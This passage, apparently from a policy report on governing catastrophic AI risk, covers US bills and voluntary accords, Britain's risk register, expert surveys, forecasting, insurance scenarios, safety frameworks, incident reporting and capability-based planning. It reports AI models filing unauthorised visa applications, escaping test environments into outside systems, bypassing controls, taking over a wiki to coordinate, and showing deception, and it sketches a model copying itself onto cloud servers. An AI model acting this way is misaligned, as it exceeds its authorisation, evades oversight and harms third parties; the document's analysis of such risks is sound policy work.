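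|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main feature | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval before a model's release | Government safety standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

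The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, comes closest to addressing warnings about loss of control. It would let the government limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the resources used to develop it, and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. The bill would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. However, most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect, which Hashim and colleagues consider very long given how fast AI is advancing.

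Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which improves the bills' chances of getting a vote. But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate and then the signature of a president who calls the danger a hoax. Trahan's original bill had a Republican co-leader, Jay Obernolte, who has not formally joined the new one.

Companies are also trying to shape policy. Sacks has endorsed a campaign operation worth more than $100 million that supports Trump's AI agenda and opposes candidates who want tougher rules. Firms that warn about catastrophe lobby too. In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder.

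### From a voluntary accord to deadlines

Two weeks after the "hoax" posts, Trump invited more than a dozen technology executives to the White House and told reporters that "there should be tremendous self-regulation" (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*). On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, signed a one-page accord with him. It called for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump described it as "morally binding", which meant that nobody could enforce it in court. Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start".

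The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The US government now officially uses the same term for ordinary chatbots that people like Yudkowsky use for a machine that might kill everyone.

In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The SI Force began by telling AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*) called the directive a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. A State Department spokesman said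 an Anthropic model had prompted the directive by submitting visa applications while being tested.

The White House's AI task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report on risks to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, risks from biology and other technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses, and risks to people's control of the models (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). These risks overlap heavily with those in the warnings. But the report will come from the council that Sacks co-chairs, whose members include Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the investor Marc Andreessen.

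On 3 December the White House published dates for the companies' promises, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026 each of the six has agreed to:

- form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models
- hire an external auditor
- announce a timetable for technical safety controls.

By 31 January 2027 the companies that signed the accord are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. All of this remains voluntary. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because there is no deadline for the auditor to finish any work. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese companies that make the best freely available models did not sign.

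### Whether federal practice tightened, and why

Federal practice tightened while the president mocked the warnings. In May the White House considered a review of new models, then weakened it. By December it was demanding reports of rogue behaviour and had obtained promises of outside audits by set dates. It may also control releases informally. Hashim and colleagues write that Schiff's bill, which requires approval before release, would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

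But this control depends on the goodwill of officials and companies. The accord sets no published standard that models must meet and no penalty that a court could impose, and the next official in charge could drop the arrangement. In November PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the government's AI testing centre, the former CAISI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Trump had written that a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, and the resulting system is fairly close to that.

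Incidents best explain the change. The government says its SI Force issued its first order as a direct result of the visa applications that a company's test model filed with the State Department, and the accord followed what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Officials can object to such incidents without having a view on whether AI could cause extinction.

The midterm elections on 3 November probably affected the timing. Most Americans wanted independent safety standards, and the accord and the SI Force both appeared within five weeks of the vote. If the election had been the only motive, the effort would probably have faded afterwards, but the deadlines came a month later. By then the administration and the companies had a new political reason to act, because they could use visible self-regulation to argue against bills that a Democratic Congress may pass.

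Lobbying explains the form of the measures better than it explains why they exist. The companies defeated a 90-day review in May, and in September they got an accord they could satisfy largely by supervising themselves. Rivalry with China helped them in both cases, because any delay could be presented as helping China.

The warnings still made some difference. Coxon's posts put the subject on the front pages, and employees' support for him made it harder to treat each new incident as an isolated bug. Without the incidents, however, a president who had already called the fears a hoax could probably have waited for the coverage to fade. When Jan Leike gave a similar warning in 2024, no comparable federal action followed.

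Action came despite the ridicule, but the ridicule may have influenced what kind was possible. A president who has called the danger a hoax can more easily praise companies for policing themselves than ask Congress for a safety law. In the longer term, ridicule could also give Republicans who share the concern a reason to keep quiet. Basu reports a fear inside AI laboratories that warnings of catastrophe will become a sign of opposition to Trump. Republican support for Hawley's, Lieu's and Beyer's bills suggests that this has not happened yet.

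### Agreements between countries

The United States and China have started to discuss the dangers of AI despite their rivalry. After a summit in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. Biden and Xi had already agreed two years earlier that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

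Rivals can have good reasons to share information about accidents, because each could be harmed by the other's. That may explain the incident channel better than any change of mind about extinction. It also undercuts the claim that competition with China rules out every precaution. Setting up a telephone line requires almost no sacrifice, whereas a country that paused alone could lose its lead.

On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), a report by The Next Web.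 Three years earlier, almost every leading country had signed the Bletchley declaration, which committed them to little. The Paris promises were somewhat more specific, but far fewer governments made them.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight. He can keep the subject on the agenda of governments that would prefer to ignore it, but he cannot make them accept inspections. A framework without the United States and China would exclude most of the companies that build frontier AI.

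## Estimating the likelihood and size of worst cases

To decide how much to spend on preventing a disaster, a government needs estimates of how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Analysts can start from records for floods and car crashes, but no AI catastrophe has happened, so for AI they rely on less direct methods, such as official risk registers, expert surveys, forecasting tournaments and exercises borrowed from insurance. All of these can misjudge how likely or harmful the worst cases are, though not always in the same direction.

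### Britain's risk register

The British government keeps an internal National Security Risk Assessment and publishes a version of it for businesses, charities and local planners. The latest public version, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), came out in July and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios.

According to the UK Government's *Risk assessment methodology*, an owner, usually a department, assesses each risk. The owner first describes a reasonable worst case, which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) defines as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes. Owners must support it with evidence such as intelligence reports, data or historical precedent, according to an official account of the method released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Using the same kind of scenario for every risk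 makes comparison fair, because officials might otherwise compare a typical flood with the worst imaginable terrorist attack.

The owner then estimates how likely the scenario is to occur within two years for malicious acts, because such threats change quickly, or within five years for everything else. The owner also scores the impact from 1 to 5 by considering seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and the loss of essential services. The most severe of these determine the overall score. After experts from inside and outside government have challenged the estimates, officials place the risk on a grid with five levels of impact and five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%.

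A pandemic is rated "catastrophic", the highest impact score, with a likelihood of 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. A national power cut is also rated catastrophic but is less likely. The grid mixes two time periods, so risks in the same band are not always equally likely. A 5% chance of an attack within two years equals about a 12% chance over five years, if the danger stays constant.

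### Where AI falls

AI is not listed as a separate risk on this grid. The government treats it as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term challenge that gradually erodes security, the economy or people's way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 such risks, which officials assess by a separate method. Owners of other risks must still show how AI could make those risks worse, for instance by automating cyberattacks.

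The minister Dan Jarvis was asked in Parliament whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. He did not promise to include them, but said the government keeps all the risks under review and pointed to the chronic risks analysis and the technology department's separate register of AI risks, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary answers.

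The chronic label suits gradual changes such as job losses or growing dependence on AI, but it poorly describes sudden events such as the breach of Hugging Face or an attack with a weapon that AI helped to design.

The method also excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or less likely than once in 100,000 years, according to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins et al., 2026). The paper's sources for these limits date from 2018 and 2021, and the two-year limit may have changed, since the 2026 guide looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards. But even five years is too short for a danger that many people expect in the 2030s.

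The limit on likelihood matters because even a very unlikely disaster can still have a high expected toll. A disaster with a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of killing everyone in Britain has an expected toll of nearly 700 deaths a year, which a planner would not ignore from any other cause. The impact scale has a similar problem at the top, because a disaster that kills tens of thousands of people and one that kills everybody both score 5.

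The register therefore understates the most extreme outcomes by design. That is defensible in a guide for emergency planners, who can do little about extinction with stockpiles and response teams. But the absence of an AI catastrophe from the grid is not evidence that the government has found the risk negligible.

### A correct ranking and the wrong plan

Mengesha and colleagues recount that an influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020. Officials were right to fear a pandemic most, but they had planned for flu and did not anticipate a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as Covid-19. A plan that relies on finding and isolating people who feel ill works badly against such a disease.

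The method made this mistake more likely. The UK Government's *National risk register of civil emergencies* explains that officials chose a "challenging" version of each scenario after excluding highly implausible ones. Planners were therefore given a single disease to prepare for, with its own pattern of spread. The register had a separate entry for new infectious diseases, but the 2017 edition suggested that one might kill up to 100 people in Britain. Covid-19, which was a disease of this kind, killed more than 200,000, over 2,000 times the register's worst case.

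The current guide is more flexible. It describes a pandemic of "disease X", an unknown pathogen that makes up to half the population ill, and notes that the true share could be higher or lower. It also recommends preparing for consequences that many disasters share, such as the loss of essential services. Such preparation would help with AI too, because even if the register gave "an attack using AI" the highest possible score, a hospital still wouldn't know whether to expect a computer virus or a pathogen.

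A 2022 US law required the government to assess threats to civilisation as a whole, and the research organisation RAND published the assessment in 2024. It covers asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war, severe climate change and AI. RAND judged that the risks from impacts and supervolcanoes were steady, while the other four were increasing or could increase within a decade. It gave no agreed probability for an AI catastrophe, but emphasised that AI could make the other dangers worse.

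Unlike the British approach, this one does not exclude extreme outcomes. But readers who see a calculated frequency for asteroids and none for AI may give asteroids more weight simply because they have a number. RAND's caution could therefore also lead officials to underestimate the risk of extreme outcomes.

### Asking a panel of experts

The most detailed recent attempt to quantify AI's worst cases is a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see one another's answers and reasons in between. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous professor to sway the group, and the repeated rounds let people correct misunderstandings.

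*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. It covered 24 kinds of risk, and participants rated only those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this twice, first assuming no new AI-specific safeguards and then assuming "pragmatic and cost-effective" ones. The table shows the average probability of catastrophe for five of the risks.

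| Risk | No new safeguards | With pragmatic safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's | about 17% | 9% |

Without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of turning catastrophic. Even with safeguards, none fell below 5%.

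These figures are startling, but "catastrophic" covers very different outcomes. A risk counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or certain intangible harms, such as a global loss of privacy. If each death is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would be a hundred times the financial threshold. Losses of $100 billion are much easier to imagine. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it after people who tested the survey pointed out that some risks already did more damage than that each year. Experts could have given the same answer whether they expected a very bad year for online fraud or a plague.

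Combining the risks as if they were separate would also be wrong. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading because catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, since a biological weapon designed with AI could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability.

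### Selection, anchoring and disagreement

People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 experts directly or through nominations, and 163 of them took part. Others volunteered through a public form or came through professional networks. In a hypothetical field where half the experts put a risk at 20% and half at 2%, the average is 11%. If 30% of the worried half respond but only 10% of the others do, the survey's average will be 15.5%. Asking people to rate only their own specialities could add to the effect, since people often choose a speciality because they think it is important.

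Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or scale one sees. A participant who had no idea how bad things would get might have spread the 100 points evenly over the five levels, putting 20% on catastrophe. The highest average in the study was 21.5%. This does not show that anyone answered that way, but researchers could check by splitting the top level into two, one for losses above $100 billion and one for more than a million deaths. If the combined probability of the two were higher than before, that would suggest the number of levels had partly shaped the answers.

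In the later rounds, the survey showed participants charts of the group's answers and pre-filled their own earlier ones. Participants who moved towards the group might have learned something or simply followed the majority, while those who kept their answers might have had good reasons or wanted to save time.

The averages also hide disagreement. If nine experts put a risk at 1% and the tenth at 91%, the mean is 10%, though nobody gave an answer near 10%. Saeri and colleagues reported means, and found that experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. When asked about the risk that AI would pursue its own goals, one expert thought that by 2030 leading models could complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks on their own and carry out sustained attacks on infrastructure. Others thought AI had no goals of its own. Showing experts each other's reasons cannot settle a dispute like this if they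 already know those reasons and find them unconvincing.

More intensive discussion does not seem to reduce the disagreement much either. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies predictions, brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. They read, argued and questioned one another for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The two estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

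Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. They would if the catastrophe meant a million deaths, but the survey figures probably overstate the chance of that, since worried experts were more likely to take part and financial losses alone could count as a catastrophe. The figures also understate how bad the worst outcomes could be, because the top severity level groups a loss of $100 billion with extinction.

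### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute also ran the 2022 tournament in which superforecasters thought an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad was very unlikely. The tournament's main purpose was to estimate risks to humanity. The superforecasters' good records come mostly from questions about the next year or two. They exchanged arguments with subject specialists, and both groups revised their answers over several months. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

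Saeri and colleagues quote estimates from forecasting tournaments that put the probability of a catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. These are far below the Delphi panel's figures, partly because the tournament definition of catastrophe required about 800 million deaths. On Britain's grid, the Delphi estimate for weapons and cyberattacks would place AI next to a pandemic, while the tournament estimates would place it in one of the two lowest likelihood bands. The choice of panel and definition could therefore greatly change how serious a risk AI appeared to be.

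Tournaments usually reward accuracy, but no one would be alive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction. For distant questions, the organisers instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. This may encourage careful thought, but it rewards knowledge of other participants' opinions more than knowledge of AI.

The forecasters' results on short-term questions do not show which group to trust on extinction. When the institute checked them in 2025, superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate, and both had underestimated AI's progress. Forecasters' accuracy was also only weakly related to their views on extinction. The superforecasters' low estimates probably rely too much on the past, which is a poor guide to a technology that changes this fast, so they are more likely to understate the chance of the worst outcomes than overstate it. The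 specialists' estimates may be too high, because many specialists chose their field out of concern about AI's risks.

The institute's newer panels focus on events that are closer or easier to define. One regularly surveys several hundred AI experts and can compare many of their answers with what happens. Another, in 2025, surveyed 46 biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. That estimate rose to 1.5% if AI could match a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, but fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also introduced safeguards, including checks on orders for synthetic DNA.

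Tests that year suggested that a model had already reached that level, which most of those experts had not expected until after 2030. Their conditional answers were still useful because the experts had said in advance what such a result should change. The answers also imply that the safeguards would remove nearly three-quarters of the risk. Most surveys of AI risk do not ask how much a precaution would reduce it.

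### Inventing disasters for insurers

People who rate a list of risks may never consider a disaster that is missing from it. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to extend such lists, to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that nothing can be worse than the worst event so far.

Their model is American terrorism insurance. The government gives insurers detailed accounts of invented attacks and asks what each would cost them. In one, a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and scatters radioactive caesium, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers have to estimate the damage to property, the loss of business and the cost of treating workers, even though no such attack has ever happened.

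Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, and also ask how often each event is likely to occur:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates its frequency and the loss it would cause.
3. The agency combines these estimates with those for real events, publishes the result and starts on another story.

If an event happens λ times a year on average and causes an average loss of ξ, the expected annual loss is λξ. An analyst who relies mainly on past events will notice only a fraction π of the imagined risks, and so will miss (1 − π)λξ of the expected annual loss.

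For example, suppose a familiar kind of AI accident happens once a decade and costs $1 billion, for an expected loss of $100 million a year. Scenario writers then imagine two other kinds. One has a 1% annual chance of causing a $50 billion loss, which adds $500 million a year. The other has a 0.1% annual chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, which adds $1 billion, bringing the total to $1.6 billion a year. An analyst who counts only a fifth of the imagined risk would estimate $400 million, a quarter of the total.

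Frightening stories could also push estimates too high. The main protection is to keep the writers separate from the underwriters, who can judge a gripping story to be almost impossible. Separation fails if the underwriters are frightened too. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that exaggerated estimates could then lead regulators to block or delay AI needlessly, and that this is more likely in the early rounds.

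Detailed scenarios are also hard to price. The chance of a bomb at a particular street corner on a particular morning is close to zero, so underwriters have to estimate how often any attack of that kind will happen. If two scenarios belong to the same class, adding their losses counts some of the risk twice. The model also assumes that underwriters' errors cancel out on average, but they could all keep making the same mistake if there are no real disasters to correct it.

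If the underwriters are level-headed, the method probably understates the tail on balance, because it ignores slow-moving harms and cannot include disasters that nobody has imagined. The method's accuracy is unknown because Carpenter and colleagues offer a proposal and a mathematical model rather than results from real underwriters.

Writing scenarios could be useful even if the numerical estimates are poor. One scenario involves a terrorist who uses AI to design a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. Going through the events in order shows where someone could intervene, for instance by detecting the request to the AI model, checking laboratories' supplies or warning passengers.

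### Reporting evidence without a single number

The *International AI Safety Report* gives no overall probability of catastrophe. For each risk, it describes what the evidence shows, what is missing and where experts disagree. On loss of control, for example, it separates what current systems can do, which researchers can test, from what future systems might do, which experts dispute. Readers can therefore see which disagreements further testing might resolve.

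A finance minister cannot use a paragraph like that in a calculation, and may end up treating an unquantified risk as zero. The report also has to satisfy a large group of experts, which tends to favour moderate wording, as it did at the IPCC. It can also go out of date within months, as the breach of Hugging Face that summer showed. The report is therefore more likely to lead readers to underestimate the tail risk than to overestimate it, although its chairman, Bengio, gives prominent warnings himself.

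The World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, describes evidence and severity separately for five groups of risks in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). For crime and misuse, the report finds strong evidence and substantial harm already. For catastrophic and existential risks, it finds that the evidence comes mainly from tests and expert judgement, but the consequences could be severe. Separating evidence from severity makes it harder to mistake thin evidence for a small danger. But the report sets no numerical thresholds for urgency or potential consequences, so two governments could accept all its findings and still spend very different amounts on prevention.

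## Preparing for worst cases when experts disagree on the odds

Governments usually estimate how likely and how harmful each danger is, as in a risk register, and prepare for the ones that rank highest. This is hard to do for AI, because well-informed people can argue for eight weeks and still give estimates that differ by a factor of more than 150. The alternative, which Mengesha and colleagues call "monitor-and-adapt", is to agree in advance which signs to watch and what to do if they appear. Planners already use it in American defence, financial supervision and Dutch flood protection.

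People can often agree on such a plan without agreeing on the odds. Suppose a worried official puts the chance of an AI disaster at 40%, a sceptical one puts it at 1%, and a precaution is worth taking only if the chance is above 10%. The officials disagree about whether to take it now. But suppose a warning sign appears in 90% of cases where the disaster is coming and in 5% of cases where it is not.

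| | Worried official's estimate | Sceptical official's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 40% | 1% |
| If the sign appears | 92% | 15% |
| If it does not appear | 7% | 0.1% |

Both estimates are above 10% if the sign appears and below 10% if it does not. The two officials can therefore agree today to take the precaution if the sign appears and otherwise wait. This rule works only if they both trust the sign and the precaution will still be effective after the sign appears. The sign also has to be fairly accurate. If it appeared in 20% of the safe cases, the sceptic's estimate would rise to only about 4%, and the officials would disagree again.

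### Indicators

An indicator is a measurable sign, chosen in advance, that a given scenario is becoming more likely. A good one appears while there is still time to act and seldom appears when there is no danger. People who disagree about AI should also be able to agree on what the result was, or they will argue about the measurement instead of the odds.

Some indicators measure what AI systems can do, such as METR's estimates of the longest software task that AI can complete half the time. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, predicted that the best model would manage tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five at the time. By early March a newer model had reached about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR had few very long tasks to test models on, and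 it often had to guess how long they would take a person. If a government had promised to act when a model reached 40 hours, about one working week, nobody could have told whether this model had done so.

In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A test can stop being informative just when its result matters most, so someone has to build harder tests before models outgrow the old ones.

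Vague definitions cause trouble too. *Six milestones for AI automation* (Cotra, 2026) points out that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the forecast. It defines full automation of AI research as the point where the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. This definition is clear, but no company is going to run that test, so an observer would need a substitute, such as the share of research projects that AI completes without help.

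Other indicators count things that have gone wrong. The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, monitors news reports of AI incidents and hazards. According to figures quoted by the World Internet Conference, it recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, a yearly rate of at least 6,900, or about 50% more than in 2025. But software collects the reports from the media, so the total also rises when journalists take more interest in AI. The total is also of little use for judging the risk of catastrophe, because most of the records concern harms such as fraud and fake content. A count of near misses, such as AI agents leaving the environment their operators put them in, would be more useful, but only if companies report them.

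### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific measure if AI reaches a specified danger threshold. For example, a company might promise to strengthen its safeguards and its protection against theft before releasing any model that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. The company can make this promise without predicting when such a model will arrive.

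The company also needs an early-warning test that a model will pass before it reaches the threshold. How much earlier depends on how quickly the ability grows. Suppose the ability doubles every four months, the company tests for it every two months, and the safeguards take six months to build. Up to eight months can pass between a model reaching the warning level and the safeguards being ready, enough time for the ability to double twice. The company should therefore set the warning level at no more than a quarter of the threshold.

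Twelve companies published safety frameworks with similar promises after the Seoul summit in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared them with practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In their ideal framework, when a measure of risk reaches a certain level, a matching measure of control must reach a certain level too. If it can't, the company pauses development or deployment until it does.

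Researchers scored 12 AI companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice among its competitors on each criterion would have scored 54%. Much of the shortfall was therefore not due to technical obstacles. The gap was widest in governance (who makes decisions and who checks them). Seven of the companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

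The wording was often too vague to hold companies to. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about major steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Several measured their risk against that of competitors, which would let the whole industry become less careful without any one company breaking its promise. Some had weakened commitments in later versions without clear justification.

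These scores are based on companies' documents, and a company can behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Stelling and colleagues, of the risk-management organisation SaferAI, also chose a demanding standard that one of them had helped to write. They accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Even so, an outsider probably couldn't tell whether a company had kept a promise to pause "as appropriate".

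Laws have begun to give the frameworks some force. Developers can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires them to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California can fine a company for breaking its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company can therefore reduce its risk of a fine by promising less in its framework.

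### Incident reporting

According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's reporting law has applied since January 2026 and the EU's since 2 August, and New York's will apply from January 2027. But when the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, it found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

The disclosures of summer 2026 showed that reporting one incident can bring others to light. On 21 July OpenAI announced that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that the company's test records showed three occasions on which a Claude model had reached the internet and entered an outside organisation's real systems. Anthropic urged other laboratories to search their records.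 According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that another Claude model had taken unauthorised actions in the institute's tests.

Anthropic explained in September that, in its cases, it had told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but the model did have access because someone had set up the test environment wrongly. Once a company has published a mistake like this, other laboratories can easily check their own test environments for it. In OpenAI's case, according to the World Internet Conference, a model had bypassed its controls, so laboratories also need to test whether their own controls would hold. In the British case, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose, so checking for accidental connections would not have prevented it.

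Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first used AI agents to scan 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, which it disclosed on 9 September. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others. This is somewhat reassuring, but the wider search may have missed incidents too.

All of these disclosures depended on companies and testers choosing to look and to publish, which they don't always do. OpenAI seems to have known for months before the public did about a separate incident in which its agents took over a small wiki to coordinate their work (Moody, 2026, *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*). A legal duty to report makes it harder for a company to delay. But if the duty covers only incidents that cause serious harm, it will exclude many near misses, which can provide a warning before serious harm occurs. Someone also has to be able to use the reports.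 Mengesha and colleagues observe that reporting laws depend on a government office that can work out what happened, contain it and repair the damage.

### Capability-based planning

Capability-based planning starts from what a government would need to be able to do. American defence and homeland security planners have used it for years. In an August 2026 paper, Mengesha and colleagues adapted it to AI crises in four steps:

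1. **Choose varied scenarios.** They took four kinds of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each, they picked three yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone intends the harm, and looked for a scenario to fit every combination of answers. Three questions have 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations.
2. **List what a government might do.** Each capability combines an action with a target, such as "contain" with "computing power". There were 65.
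3. **Rate each capability in each scenario.** Raters first answer three yes-or-no questions, or gates. Does the scenario create a need for the capability? Could a competent government use it in time without special preparation? Would the response fail without it? They then score its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3.
4. **Apply a decision rule.** A cautious government and a bold one can use the same ratings and select different capabilities.

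The first step helps planners avoid preparing just for whatever is on people's minds. The US government once used 15 scenarios for national emergency planning, and 12 of them involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

One example is an unreleased model that copies itself onto rented cloud servers. For threats involving loss of control, the three questions are whether the AI capability is concentrated or widespread, whether the harm is tangible, and whether AI has already begun to improve itself. Suppose that only one developer has the model, that it damages other computers, and that it has not improved itself. Suppose also that the developer notices after six hours, that all the copies are still with one cloud provider on day two, and that they are running in several countries by day ten.

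The ability to cut off the servers, for example, is needed from the start, but a government can't act on an escape that nobody has noticed. The raters therefore judge the effect of a cutoff at six hours, when it would stop every copy. It would still work on day two but not on day ten, so a prepared government is one that could find the right provider and obtain the legal power to give it orders within two days. A government that has never planned for this probably couldn't. The ratings below are invented to show how the method works.

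| Capability | Needed | Usable without preparation | Response fails without it | Effectiveness | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off the servers that run the copies | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
| Put one agency in charge, with contacts at AI companies, cloud providers and allied governments | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 1 |
| Shut down all commercial cloud computing in the country | Yes | No | No | 3 | 3 |

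A "no-regret" rule accepts anything that scores at least 2 for effectiveness and at most 2 for side effects, so it selects the first two measures. A rule that accepts only decisive measures with tolerable side effects selects the first, and one that allows no harm to third parties selects the second. No rule in the pilot would select the national shutdown. The planners repeat this for every scenario and count how often each capability passes.

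In the pilot, most rules gave nearly the same ranking. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries came near the top under almost all of them, so a government could start on these before deciding how much risk to accept. The main exception was the rule that counts only decisive measures, which favoured containing AI systems already in use. Naming a lead agency for each kind of crisis and checking which contacts a government already has would cost little. Governments have tended to build these networks of contacts during a crisis, as they did in the financial crash of 2007–08 and the Covid pandemic.

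A response to loss of control looked hardest to improvise. Some scenarios needed up to 12 of the 13 capabilities the team had rated, with no substitute for any of them. If each of the 12 had an independent 90% chance of working, the chance of all of them working would be only 28%.

These results are very provisional. The team rated 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, without a panel of outside experts. Nobody knows how well most of these measures would work, because no government has tried them. The results also depend on the choice of scenarios, since every scenario counts equally and a different team would have written different ones. A government would still need indicators and thresholds to decide when to spend money on a capability that is expensive to keep ready, because the method does not settle that.

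### Thresholds tested in 2026

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had shown more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks its users had authorised.

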